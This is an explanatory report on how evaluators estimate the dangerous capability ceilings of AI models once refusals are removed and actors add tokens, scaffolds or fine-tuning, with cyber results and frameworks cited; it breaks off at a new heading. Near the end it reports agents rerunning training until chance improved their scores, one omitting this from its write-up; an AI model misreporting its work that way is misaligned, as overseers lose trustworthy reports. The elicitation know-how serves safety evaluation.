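# Accounting for test-time adaptation when estimating dangerous capability ceilings

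## What a capability ceiling is and how a model can improve after training

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do serious harm or help someone else do it, for example by breaking into a defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run them too. The results inform the decision about whether to release the model and with what protections.

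A model can become more capable after testing. Its users can let it work for longer, connect it to better tools, feed the results of its attempts back to it, or train it further on the task they care about. Any such change counts as test-time adaptation if someone makes it while the model is in use and it improves performance on the task. To estimate how dangerous a model could become, an evaluator therefore has to estimate the effect of work that other people will do after release, and has to guess their budgets and skills.

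### What the tests decide

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers write their thresholds into documents that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls frontier AI safety frameworks. Under a typical framework, the company takes certain measures if a model reaches a certain level. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

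OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The Critical level restricts development as well as release. A model would reach this level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, and OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

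In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run. A security incident involving the company Hugging Face also contributed to these steps.

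Decisions other than release are also at stake. An example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, from the nonprofit evaluator METR (2024), lists whether a developer can safely keep the model at all, given that someone might steal it; whether staff may use it internally; and whether to build an improved version.

OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra lacked Critical abilities, though it did not claim that Astra had them. For years, developers relied on inability arguments: a model is safe to release because it cannot do the harmful task even when testers try hard to make it succeed. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. An inability argument rests entirely on failed attempts, so its strength depends on how well a failed attempt shows that the model cannot do the task.

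### Why a score is a lower bound

When a model breaks into a test machine, the tester has learned that it can. A memorised solution or a lucky guess could still mislead, but otherwise the matter is settled. A failure has many more possible explanations. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) gives some mundane ones: a bug cut off the task instructions before they reached the model, or the model handed in an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unspent. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a token budget is the number it may use before the tester stops the run.)

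Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the techniques: prompting the model to split a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of it criticise one another's work. Longer runs and further training are also elicitation techniques.

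Since no tester can try everything, METR suggests sorting the remaining failures by how easily someone else could fix them. It calls a failure spurious if a bug fix, a better tool or a little extra training would remove it on nearly all tasks. The tester should fix spurious failures or count those runs as successes. METR calls a failure "real" if, for example, the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. The tester should try to fix real failures on practice tasks and, if that doesn't work, count them as failures. METR calls a third kind tradeoffs, because fixing them on one task would cause problems on others. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, and telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt on others. METR lets the tester choose how to treat tradeoffs, within rules.

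METR said that it had not tested this scheme experimentally and that its recommendations were reasoned guesses. METR's *Resources* also notes that testers will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat a failure as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss an easily fixable limitation.

Even a careful test records only what one team managed to bring out of the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a 2026 paper on the governance of offensive AI, treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound, because an outsider with better tools, more computing power or a different hunch about the model's strengths can exceed it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, adds that a capability claim is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the capability was elicited. A score of 30% means the model can score at least 30% when a team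 tests it as this one did. Whether any amount of testing could supply an upper bound is a separate, harder question.

### Refusing is different from being unable

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines scores zero whether or not it could have done the task. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures, reasoning that a small amount of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen data or tasks) is likely to remove them.

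*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for studying open models, measures how often a model responds to dangerous questions, separately measures its ability on harmless questions from related fields, and multiplies the two. If a model responds to 10% of dangerous questions and gets 60% of the related harmless ones right, its effective dangerous capability is 6%. If someone then removes the refusals so that it responds to 95%, the figure rises to 57%, even though the model has learned nothing new. A capable model can therefore score low because it refuses to answer. The method can overestimate dangerous capability, since a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

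Evaluators are therefore meant to measure ceilings with refusals removed. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, commits developers to give their testing teams access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" version if one exists, and to fund the engineering work of finding refusals that artificially lower the estimates. The baseline needs refusals removed too, because if a tester compares the ordinary, refusing model with a further-trained one, part of any rise may come from refusals disappearing. Comparing two non-refusing versions isolates the ability that the training added. A developer can still argue that refusals and other safeguards make a release safe, but that argument needs its own evidence about the safeguards.

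### The ceiling depends on the actor and the budget

The capability ceiling is the highest performance a model could reach on a task after all the adaptation that a specified actor could afford. If S(*x*) is the model's score after adaptation *x*, then:

C(actor) = the maximum of S(*x*) over every adaptation *x* that the actor can pay for and has the access to carry out

elicitation gap = C(actor) − measured score

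The definition has to include the actor because a model's ceiling depends on who is using it. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario.

An invented example makes the definition concrete. A tester gives a non-refusing model 100 hacking tasks, one attempt each, with a modest token budget, and it solves 30. Three adaptations are available:

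| Adaptation | Cost | Access needed | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts per task, with more tokens for each | $2,000 | an ordinary paid account | 42% |
| A loop that returns the result of each attempt to the model | $15,000 | an ordinary paid account | 55% |
| Further training on each task | $60,000 | a copy of the model | 70% |

A lone criminal with $5,000 can afford only the extra attempts, so that person's ceiling is 42% and the elicitation gap is 12 points. A criminal group with $50,000 can afford the loop, or the loop and the extra attempts together for $17,000. The ceiling is the highest score from any affordable method or combination of methods, so if the two together reach 60%, the group's ceiling is 60% and its gap is 30 points. A state agency with a stolen copy of the model and $1 million has a ceiling of at least 70%.

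If the threshold is 50%, the recorded score of 30% is reassuring about the lone criminal but not about the group. The ceiling can also change without any change to the model. If the developer publishes the model and the price of further training drops to $40,000, the group's ceiling rises to at least 70%.

Real evaluators try only a few of the possible adaptations, so their best result is a lower bound on C. They may learn how far it falls below C only when someone else does better. In the meantime, METR suggests checking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks.

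### Three families of adaptation

The adaptations in the table represent three families, and distinguishing them requires some basic machine learning. A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights in gradient steps. In each step, a program computes which small change to each weight would reduce the model's error, then moves all the weights slightly in that direction. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and the gradient steps make the rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so the model uses the same weights for every user's request.

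*Sensi* (2026), a paper about game-playing agents, divides test-time methods in much the same way, into those that use more computation, store knowledge outside the model, or update its weights.

**More tokens and attempts.** The actor lets the model reason at greater length, continue a task for longer, or try again from the start. This uses more computation but doesn't change the model, and only the output persists. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, observes that improvements of this sort disappear when the episode ends, so the next task starts from the same place. The actor needs money for tokens and, with repeated attempts, a way to identify the one that worked. Identifying it is often trivial in hacking, because an attempt either gains access or doesn't.

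**Feedback loops that leave the weights unchanged** depend on a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions (some authors call it a harness). For example, the model writes an attack program, and the scaffold runs it and returns the error message so the model can try again. A feedback signal is any information about how good an attempt was, such as this error message, a passed software test or a numerical score. The text the model works from changes, and sometimes the scaffold does too, as notes, reusable procedures and new tools accumulate. *Sensi* stores such knowledge in a database and gives it to the model at each turn, so learning can continue over hundreds of turns. Chen and colleagues note that changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. These changes are also ordinary files that are easy to copy, so one skilled person's work can reduce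 the resources that many unskilled people need. The actor needs tokens and a usable feedback signal, but no access to the weights.

**Weight updates** are gradient steps that the actor takes on the finished model. They require text related to the task or a feedback signal, and a way to change the weights. Anyone can change weights that are public, but for a closed model the actor needs a stolen copy or a training service that the developer offers to customers.

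*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that updating every weight once on a long text takes about as much computation as generating 1.2 times as many tokens as the text contains. For a text of 100,000 tokens, each step is equivalent to generating 120,000 tokens and also requires a great deal of memory. The paper judges this untenable for answering questions about long documents. An attacker with one valuable target might still consider it worthwhile, since a hundred such steps take about as much computation as generating 12 million tokens. Other methods reduce the computation by training fewer weights. *EASE-TTT* (2026) describes updating only the weights that govern how the model looks things up in the preceding text. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

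### Test-time training and fine-tuning

A model's weights can be updated through ordinary fine-tuning or test-time training. In ordinary fine-tuning, someone trains the model once on a set of examples and then uses the result on many tasks. Test-time training updates the weights for the single task the model is working on. *EASE-TTT* describes it as adapting the model independently for each test instance, with signals taken from that instance. For example, fine-tuning a model on a thousand hacking exercises makes it better at hacking every later target without further training. Test-time training has to be repeated for each target, but it lets the model learn peculiarities of that target that no general set of exercises would contain.

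The distinction between using a model and training it is getting harder to draw. According to Chen and colleagues, test-time updates typically last for a session, but nothing prevents an actor from saving the changed weights and using them again. Researchers are now building systems that do this. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) mentions earlier work that distils each context a model meets into a LoRA adapter and keeps the adapters as a memory. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, criticises the "train then deploy" pattern for preventing models from adjusting to new information, and proposes a way for existing models to update some of their weights as they work. Chen and colleagues also survey methods that give a model a periodic "sleep" phase, which moves recent experience into its long-term weights. They conclude that the distinction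 is dissolving into a continuum of updates on different timescales.

For an evaluator, what an update is called matters less than how many targets its cost can be spread across. The cost per target falls each time an actor reuses a saved update, whereas an update that helps with only one target has to be worth its full cost there. A reusable update that takes $60,000 to train can therefore be too expensive for someone who wants to attack a single small company but cheap for someone with a list of a hundred, at $600 per company.

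## Choosing whose adaptation to test for

A capability ceiling depends on the actor, so the evaluator has to begin by specifying the actor's access, budget and skill. Access comes first because it determines what money can buy. For example, a customer who can only send text to a model on someone else's computers can't train it, whatever their budget.

### Four kinds of access

| Actor | Possible adaptation | Can the provider notice and stop it? | Can the provider undo the release? |
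|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted model | More tokens and attempts; feedback loops | Often: it can monitor use, block requests and ban accounts | Yes, by withdrawing the model, though customers keep their outputs and scaffolds |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | All three families, but only the kinds of weight update that the service offers | Often: it can also inspect the training data and test the resulting model | Yes, by closing the service and deleting the tuned versions |
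| Anyone with open or stolen weights | All three families | No | No |
| The developer itself | All three families, with the original training data and unpublished methods | Only through its own internal controls | It can stop using the model, provided nobody has copied it |

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. Hosting doesn't guarantee a low capability ceiling. METR warns that even if nobody can steal the model, it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a case in which two researchers improved a model's performance on a set of hacking tests by up to 20 times by giving it tools and letting it reason in writing.

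The provider's advantage is that it can scan requests for signs of misuse and reserve risky abilities for vetted customers. Detection will miss some cases, since a criminal's request to exploit a software flaw can look just like a security tester's. But the provider can also withdraw the model from everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable to the public under a US export-control directive, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

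A fine-tuning service lets customers adapt a model with their own training data while the provider keeps the weights. How much this raises the capability ceiling depends on how much freedom the service allows. After trying to improve agents itself, METR thought much better results were likely with access to the weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service. The provider sees the training data, which gives it more warning of misuse than it gets from an ordinary customer, but a legitimate security firm would also send hacking exercises.

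Once someone holds the weights, the provider can't see what they do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that attackers are then on essentially the same footing as the evaluators. A thief may keep stolen weights private and needs the hardware to run them, whereas an open release is available to anyone, including people who find a use for it later. A developer that wants to leave thieves out of the estimate needs separate evidence that its security would stop them.

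The developer is the best-equipped actor. Its ability to adapt its models matters for decisions about internal use and for thresholds on AI self-improvement, where the worry is what those models could do in the developer's own laboratories. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has already post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

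Whose adaptation to test for therefore depends largely on the decision the evaluation will inform. Before a hosted release, the evaluator has to consider customers and people who might steal the model, while before an open release the relevant actor is the most capable person or organisation in the world that might want to misuse it.

### How much elicitation is enough

An evaluator who knows what access the actor has must still decide how hard to try to enhance the model. Shah and colleagues ask for an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". They reject a stricter rule, under which the evaluator would put in more effort than the attacker, adjusted for quality, as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They also concede that a model can always be improved further, so there is no clear point at which to stop, and they call the right amount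 of enhancement an open question.

METR instead starts from the methods, and aims to measure the ability that "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" would make accessible. To avoid doing all the enhancement up front, evaluators sort the model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. METR intended the work to be manageable for a small, experienced team within a month. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, which is useful because another team can later prove them wrong.

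The AI Security Institute (AISI) proposes using elicitation experiments to represent several kinds of attacker. An attacker needs subject expertise both to write good prompts and to judge the answers. A trained microbiologist with no programming experience and a ransomware gang with no biologist would have different capability ceilings with the same model, and neither would have the higher ceiling on every task.

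These approaches can give different answers. In the invented hacking test, the ceiling was 42% for a lone criminal with $5,000, 60% for a criminal group with $50,000 and at least 70% for a state agency with a stolen copy. AISI's approach would produce all three figures. Google DeepMind's would produce only the figure for the "motivated bad actor", so most of the argument would be about who that is. Under METR's approach, the result depends on whether further training on each task counts as plausible, and METR gives theft of the model as one reason to count it. If the threshold were 50%, the model would pass if tested for the lone criminal and fail if tested for either of the others.

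Reporting several ceilings seems most useful, because it shows the decision-maker which assumption the result depends on. But it takes more work, and someone still has to guess what each actor can do, which is hardest for states. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes that states' maximum capability is classified, and that an actor may invest heavily in elicitation once a model offers something new enough to justify the expense.

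Developers have tended to state the principle without giving numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety documents, gave one framework 75% for its account of whether elicitation matches the efforts of likely attackers. That framework says testers should extrapolate their resources to those of the relevant actors, and lists fine-tuning and multi-agent setups among the methods. The graders wanted to know what resources it assumed and how much computing power the fine-tuning used. OpenAI has been more specific in at least one case, assuming an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

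Whatever standard the evaluator picks, other people need to be able to check the work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer might argue that its system can't carry out serious cyberattacks, recommends documenting the elicitation and giving independent reviewers the report and the transcripts of individual runs. It also treats fine-tuning as evidence that the elicitation was adequate.

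### The objection that testing goes too far

An evaluator who tests beyond any real attacker's means will overstate the risk. If a model becomes dangerous only after a million dollars of specialist training, and nobody with both the money and the motive can access the weights, a high score reflects a situation that won't occur. The developer may then delay a useful model or impair it with safeguards, and the testers will have spent their time on the wrong problem. METR insists on elicitation but designed its example protocol to avoid being overly conservative.

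The counterargument is that today's expensive method will get cheaper. In the invented example, even the lone criminal could afford it if training costs fell twelvefold and the weights were public. The price of using models has at times fallen faster than that. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of hacking tasks that two models of similar overall ability both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. The drop was much smaller for another pair, from $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 to $6.12 for the open GLM-5.2. These are advertised prices for running a model, so they don't show that training costs have fallen as quickly.

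Scaffolds are even easier to share, so an evaluator who considers only the attackers active on release day will miss the people who download a scaffold a year later.

Which actors to test for depends on whether the provider can undo the release. The provider of a hosted model can test again when a cheaper adaptation method appears, and add safeguards or withdraw the model if the result is bad. It can therefore reasonably test for the actors who might exist before the next scheduled test. Openly released weights can't be withdrawn or safeguarded after a bad result, so the evaluator has to consider every actor who might use them for as long as the model is worth using. Defences may also improve in that time, and Shah and colleagues expect developers to revise their thresholds as society adapts. But an evaluator who counts on this has to forecast the defenders' progress as well as the attackers'.

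Developers can also avoid wasted effort by delaying the full evaluation until a model approaches a danger threshold. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post with recommendations for developers, accepts weak elicitation as long as the developer is doing the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses the threshold. For example, a model that fails the easiest tasks doesn't need a million-dollar attack simulation. However, a weakly elicited score may be too low, so a developer who relies on it may think the model is further from the threshold than it is.

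### What open-weight models change

An attacker can use the best hosted model, where the provider can monitor them, or take a somewhat weaker open model and modify it however they like. So although an evaluator testing only closed models might be able to ignore weight updates if the developer's security is good, how much weaker the open model is still matters.

AISI put the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks as of July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February at all four levels of difficulty.

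The higher figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. With 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-range planning.

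AISI says its setup probably underestimates the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. This omission matters for estimating ceilings because an attacker can train open-weight models further. The lag for models as released could be quite different from the lag after someone has spent $50,000 on each.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how the situation can change within weeks. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published it on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and shortly before the planned release of the model's weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice,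 the most serious outcome, whereas the leading closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had been given access. The simulation had no active defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't extend to well-defended targets.

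The institutes had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, which wasn't unusual for an open model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

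A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the best closed models are improving quickly. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score on ExploitBench for Astra without its production safeguards, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An open model only a few months behind can still lack the abilities that matter most. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026. If they do, an evaluator testing a closed model today can roughly estimate when open models with similar abilities will be available for anyone to train further.

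### Whether an AI agent can supply the skill

Lack of skill has so far limited actors as much as lack of money. Someone with $60,000 and the weights still has to know how to choose training data, set up the training run and notice when it has gone wrong. If an AI agent can do these things for them, evaluators can no longer assume that unskilled actors are restricted to longer runs and borrowed scaffolds.

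*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. It gave each agent a small base model, which hasn't yet been trained to be a useful assistant, and ten hours on a single high-end processor (an Nvidia H100) to make the model as good as possible at one benchmark. The agent had internet access but no starter code, data or instructions on method. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, programming, using software tools, creative writing and health advice.

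In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model, Gemma-3-4B, at writing short programs. Claude's first training run timed out after more than five hours. It then cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, trained again, fixed a problem with a missing file and used the remaining time for one more round. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. Claude usage cost $4.62, and ten hours of processor time cost up to about $30.

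Across all the tasks, the results were more modest. The best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the official versions trained by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. Showing the base models a few worked examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1%, so part of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. On competition mathematics, the best agent's models averaged only 5%.

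An attacker, however, wants one narrow ability and doesn't care if the model gets worse at everything else. Agents did much better when judged on a single ability. One trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on calling software tools correctly, against 67% for Google's official version. The benchmark's rules also restricted agents in ways that wouldn't apply to an attacker. For example, Rank and colleagues counted downloading a finished model instead of training one as cheating, but an attacker would have good reason to start from a finished model.

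Agents have become more reliable at this work since then. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts and found that frontier agents completed the whole process and beat the base model on every benchmark. In one run, Claude Code raised a model's score on school mathematics from 10% to 65% within four hours.

Models that anyone can run are also gaining this skill. *AutoTrainess* (2026) turned human experience of planning, data preparation, training and evaluation into reusable instructions, and agents given these instructions consistently outperformed agents with only a command line. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trained a fairly small open model on records of agents doing this work. On PostTrainBench, the trained model was competitive with the much larger GLM-5.2 and scored above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

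Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, did something similar with GLM-5.3. They collected 350 records of complete training projects, keeping only those where the agent closed more than half the gap between the base model and its official version. Training GLM-5.3 on the full records raised its score on six PostTrainBench tasks from 36.56 to 45.61. Leaving out the parts where the agent had made poor decisions raised it to 48.24. An attacker using an open agent with this training would not have to get past a provider's monitoring, as they would with a hosted agent.

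Models did worse than humans at inventing a new training method in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to devise a technique as good as one that humans had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the human method. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Newer models that had probably read the paper did better but still fell short of the published result.

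This is better evidence of how far agents can extend a developer's abilities than of what they offer a criminal, who can get by with published recipes. But Owen and Bye also found that the agents couldn't be trusted to report their own results. Both agents reran nearly identical training until chance produced a better score, and Sol didn't mention this in its write-up. A skilled researcher can catch this, but an unskilled attacker might pay for a useless model and believe that it works.

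None of PostTrainBench's seven benchmarks measures a dangerous skill, so applying these results to misuse requires some extrapolation. That extrapolation is most reasonable where a computer can score each attempt, as in much of hacking. In those areas, an evaluator should assume that an unskilled actor with the weights can have an agent do competent, conventional training for them. In biology, the actor would often still need someone who can tell a working protocol from one that only looks plausible, and an agent that exaggerates its results is a poor substitute for that person.

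## Testing with larger token budgets and repeated attempts

Anyone who can use a model can also give it more tokens and more attempts, so an evaluator has to measure how much these improve its performance, whichever actor the test is for. This produces a curve of success against tokens. If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, the recorded score underestimates what the model can do for an actor who can afford more tokens.

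Readers of published benchmark scores often can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that 42 of 61 published sources of benchmark results gave no token budget.

### Keeping a long run going

An agent rereads the history of its run each turn before choosing a command, so the token count grows much faster than the amount of new text. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history uses 50 million tokens in about 500 turns.

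Providers usually cache repeated text and charge less for it, so evaluators should say whether their token counts include it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave agents 100 million tokens per task, includes cached tokens in its counts. Leaving them out would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape.

The history eventually fills the context window, which is the amount of text the model can read at once. The usual solution is context compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier turns and continues from the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. Summarizing loses detail, so an agent that leaves a stolen password out of the summary may have to find it again.

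Limits on time or on the number of turns can also end a run early. They produce a flat curve that looks like the ceiling of the model's ability, so an evaluator estimating that ceiling should set these limits high enough that they rarely apply.

The last component is letting the model submit more than one answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run, and after each one they invited the model to refine its answer or try something substantially different. To avoid paying for repetition, they had a second model end the run if three or more consecutive submissions were effectively the same.

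### Turning the runs into a curve

For each run, the evaluator notes the token count at which the model first succeeded. On a pass-or-fail task, the calculation is:

S<sub>i</sub>(t) = 1 if run i has produced a correct answer by token t, and 0 otherwise

y(t) = the average of S<sub>i</sub>(t) over all the runs

Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on one hacking task, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. Four runs succeed, after 8, 12, 18 and 40 million tokens. The success rate is then 10% with a budget of 10 million tokens, 30% with 20 million and 40% with 50 million. The evaluator gets the whole curve from one set of long runs and doesn't need to repeat the test at each budget.

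This shortcut assumes that the model would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents' abilities, METR says that an agent may choose a different strategy if it knows how long it has, just as a person would plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, but says it is unclear how much this matters in practice. If it matters a lot, the low-budget end of a curve from long runs will understate what a model could do for an actor with little money.

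To check whether the curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope at the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log<sub>10</sub>(2)

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log<sub>10</sub>(2), about 0.301, gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. In the example, y was 30% at 25 million tokens and 40% at 50 million, so g = 10 / 0.301, or about 33 points per tenfold increase. The model was still improving quickly when the test ended. If the evaluator extends the failed runs to 100 million tokens and none of them succeeds, g falls to zero.

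McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as having reached a plateau if g is below 1 point, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. How strict this is depends on the number of runs. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, one success in the second half of the budget gives a g of 0.94 and two give 1.9, so a curve that meets the threshold can have at most one late success. With five runs on each of 12 tasks, a single late success gives a g of 5.5, well above the threshold.

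The absence of late successes is weak evidence when there are few runs. If 5% of runs would succeed in the second half of the budget, the true slope would be about 17 points, but an evaluator with 60 independent runs would see no late successes about one time in twenty. The 1-point rule is therefore more useful for showing that a test should continue than for showing that it can stop.

### What larger budgets added

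In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model made five runs per task under each of two feedback conditions, on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's earlier results from two hacking tests, bringing the total to twelve models and seven benchmarks.

The gains below are for the five main benchmarks, averaged across models and both feedback conditions. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

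| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual token budget | Budget in this study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Tasks at a command line | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Real software engineering | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
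| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and is an average over very different models, with a spread of 11 points either way. The benchmark is also too easy for newer models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. At that level, a larger budget can add almost nothing, so a flat curve would show only that the evaluator needs harder problems.

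The TerminalBench figure looks inconsistent with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 account of the same research. In it, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks from TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%.

The two figures start from different points. Public TerminalBench runs have time limits that vary by task from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to about 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens. AISI's 25% covers a full tenfold increase in tokens, while their 1.3 points is the gain from 7.3 million to 10 million, only about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a full tenfold increase would add about 9 points, so the curve was still rising, though less steeply than before.

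AISI's starting point is probably more relevant to existing scores. The median time limit on TerminalBench is 15 minutes, so most public runs stop near the bottom of the range and miss much more than 1.3 points. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly flattened, with almost no gain when the budget rose from about 16 million to 30 million tokens.

HealthBench scores were flat for all six models from 16,000 tokens onwards, but hardly any run came close to using its budget of 10 million tokens. Nearly all ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. The models had no tools on this benchmark, so they couldn't search the medical literature or check a calculation by running code. The result shows that the models soon ran out of things to try when they could only think and answer, so an evaluator shouldn't use a similar result to argue that more computation can't help with dangerous biology.

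On the two hacking tests, most models were still improving at the token cap. All ten models tested on a suite of 71 short hacking tasks had slopes above 1 point at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, also had slopes above 1 point at 100 million tokens. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got stuck early, and Claude Mythos Preview, whose progress levelled off after it had completed most of the attack.

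The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a less alarming result, with performance reaching a plateau past some number of tokens for every release period examined. The two findings are compatible, since a curve that is rising at 50 million tokens may flatten at 500 million. But an evaluator can't rely on a plateau that lies beyond the tested budget.

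### Telling the model whether it was right

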